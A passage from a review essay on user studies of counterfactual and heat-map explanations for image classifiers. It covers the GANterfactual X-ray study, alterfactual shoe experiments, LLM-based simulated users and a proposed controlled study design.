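The largest reported benefit comes from *GANterfactual*, the CycleGAN method for pneumonia X-rays. Mertes and colleagues analysed data from 118 online participants, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each participant saw either counterfactuals, LRP heat maps or LIME heat maps. A slider blended the X-ray into its counterfactual or heat map.

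Participants diagnosed 12 X-rays themselves and then predicted the classifier's diagnosis for each. The classifier was wrong on six, so a participant who diagnosed perfectly and assumed the classifier would agree would have scored 50% on the predictions. The table gives the advantage of counterfactuals as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

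| Outcome | Against LRP | Against LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answer | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what it looks at | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | not significant |

A d of 1.47 means that the average person with counterfactuals predicted the classifier's labels better than about 93% of those with LRP heat maps. However, participants saw the explanation for the same X-ray whose label they had to predict. A counterfactual always changes the X-ray away from the label the classifier gave it, so if moving the slider clouds the lungs, the classifier must have labeled the X-ray "healthy". A participant who noticed this could predict every label without knowing which features the classifier responds to.

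Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, warn that an explanation can leak a classifier's output. They imagine a heat map that highlights the upper half of the picture whenever the classifier detects a bird and the lower half otherwise. People could use it to predict the classifier's output perfectly without learning why the classifier gave that output.

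The descriptions are better evidence because participants wrote them afterwards. People who had seen counterfactuals mentioned cloudiness in the lungs more often than people who had seen heat maps, who often named the heart, spine or abdomen. But the researchers scored cloudiness as correct because it defined the training labels, and they did not test whether the classifier also responded to those other regions, so some answers they marked wrong may have been right.

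The study had no group without explanations and no simple baseline. *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) included a control group when testing a classifier of ankle boots and sneakers. It divided 131 participants among four conditions: no explanation, counterfactuals, "alterfactuals", and both kinds of image together. An alterfactual changes the features irrelevant to the classifier, such as the shoe's colour, as much as possible while keeping the classifier's answer the same.

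Participants predicted the classifier's answers for eight pictures, half of them misclassified. Compared with no explanation, alterfactuals improved prediction (d = 0.79), as did alterfactuals combined with counterfactuals (d = 0.97). The paper reports no significant gain for counterfactuals alone. Its other comparisons imply a d of about 0.28, which a study with 33 people per group would usually fail to detect. Satisfaction was nearly the same for all three kinds of explanation, at 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5, although their effects on prediction differed. All four groups judged the relevance of features about equally well, probably because people can guess without an explanation that a boot's shaft matters.

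The effect was very large on X-rays, but small and uncertain when the baseline was no explanation and the images were familiar. The two tasks also differ in other ways, and heat maps are poorly suited to showing cloudiness in a lung.

### The edits people draw themselves

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make the counterfactuals themselves. They took 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had got wrong and gave 42 computer science students a simple drawing tool. If the classifier had labelled a 5 as "3", for example, the students had to edit the image so that the classifier would label it "5". Half the students were told to make the smallest changes they could. A pilot with five more people used 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

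The researchers compared the drawings with the output of four methods, including REVISE and Wachter and colleagues' pixel search. People changed the images much more than the pixel-based methods did, even when told to change as little as possible. Their edits also went far past the decision boundary: the classifier gave the edited digits an average score of 0.94 for the intended class, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the four methods. For a helicopter that the classifier had taken for a mushroom, people drew rotor blades, while the methods made barely visible changes.

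Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations close to a typical member of the new class, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. The students were trying to repair a picture and knew nothing about the classifier beyond its mistake, so their drawings show what they think a 5 looks like. The researchers did not test whether seeing such drawings helps a person predict what the classifier will do. They also averaged the 42 drawings of each digit into one image before comparing it with a machine-generated one, and an average tends to look more typical than any single drawing.

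### Studies with diffusion models

The generators in these experiments all predate diffusion models. Three studies from 2025 did show participants diffusion-made images: DiffEx's attribute-recognition test, V-CECE's street-scene survey and *DEXTER*. In *DEXTER*, 100 crowd workers judged whether a generated image matched the region of a real photograph that a classifier had attended to. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well text reports reflected the presence or absence of a planted gender bias.

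These are judgements about images and texts, and none of the three studies asked people to predict the classifier's answers for new pictures or compared the explanations with a sorted grid. Better realism should make an edit easier to recognise, but participants in Sixt and colleagues' study were misled by a faint unintended change, and a realistic generator can also make such changes.

### A controlled test of heat maps

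Heat maps have not done better against a strong control. Im and colleagues gave people with machine learning experience two tasks. In the first, participants chose which of two detectors of buses and trains was more likely to be right about a picture. One detector was trained on mislabelled data and in effect detected cars, vans and trucks. In the second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a detector's answer.

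Everyone first saw 32 training examples with the detectors' answers. Some groups saw heat maps with these examples only, and others also saw them during the test. The researchers used two common heat-map methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, and also drew an "oracle" map by simple rules. The oracle map gave away the right answer.

| Heat map | Choosing the detector | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
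| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the group without heat maps. The study was small, with a margin of error of about ten points on each figure, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

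On the first task, 41.7% of the people with oracle maps mentioned the false alarms on cars and other vehicles in their descriptions, compared with 16.7% of those without maps. On the blur task, blurring never changed the detector's answer from negative to positive for a bus or train. Of the people without maps, 83.3% noticed this, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. These maps seem to have distracted people from a pattern that was plain in the detector's answers.

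The result for counterfactuals is similar. Once people can see a classifier's answers for a few dozen images, it is hard to show that also giving them an explanation improves their overall performance. Counterfactuals did help with one hidden bias.

### Replacing participants with a simulated user

People are slow and expensive to test, and their answers vary. *ConSim* (2025) replaces the participant with a language model. The model is given the explanation and some examples with the classifier's answers, then predicts the classifier's answers for new examples. The explanation's score is the accuracy of these predictions. A developer can repeat this for hundreds of methods and settings, using the same model each time. Im and colleagues cite an earlier automated simulation that gave results similar to those from people. Bender and colleagues' retraining test uses the same reasoning, but the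 score is how much the classifier improves.

But the score depends on the simulator. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained language models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five simulators of different strength. The explanations helped the weak simulators and hurt the strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out that simulators can also bypass the explanation by working out the answer from the input, in which case even a good explanation doesn't help them.

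Both results concern text, but the second problem applies equally to a vision model that already recognises pneumonia. With images, viewers may also miss a change that a network can detect. Sixt and colleagues trained a network to measure the properties in their counterfactuals, and it detected the faint background change. Its measurements could not have predicted that 29 people would see no change and 12 would draw the wrong conclusion. A simulated user can rule out methods whose images contain no usable information, but it can't show whether a person would find the information in the remaining methods' images.

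### A design that would settle the question

The experiment needs classifiers whose behaviour the researchers know. One could rely on a copyright tag planted in photographs of faces, and another on a subtler cue such as lighting. A third should have no planted shortcut, to measure how often people report a shortcut when none was planted. Before recruiting participants, the researchers would change each cue in real photographs without using a generator and confirm that the classifier responds as planned.

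All participants would first study the same grid of images sorted by the classifier's output, then predict its answers for new photographs. They would then be split at random into three groups, shown either more sorted images, counterfactuals or heat maps. Each group would get the same number of pictures and the same amount of time. Everyone would then predict the classifier's answers for another set of photographs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses such a before-and-after test with both people and language models.

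The test photographs must come without explanations, which could give away the answer. They should also include cases where the shortcut and the label disagree, such as smiling faces without the tag and unsmiling faces with it. After making their predictions, participants would write down the properties they think the classifier uses, and only then rate a list that includes irrelevant ones. The study can measure satisfaction last, as a secondary result.

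The counterfactuals should come from at least two generators, including a diffusion model, so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one generator. The researchers would preregister the main comparison, which is whether participants' predictions improve more after seeing counterfactuals than after seeing more sorted images.

Detecting an effect of 0.28, the size implied by the shoe experiment, takes about 200 people per group. Sixt and colleagues estimated that comparing one new method with their baseline would cost around £1,400, or nearly £9 per participant, so 600 people would cost a little over £5,000. A study of medical images would cost far more because it would need radiologists, as lay participants can't tell a clinical sign from an artefact. Running simulated users on the same photographs would add little to the cost and show how well their scores predict people's scores.
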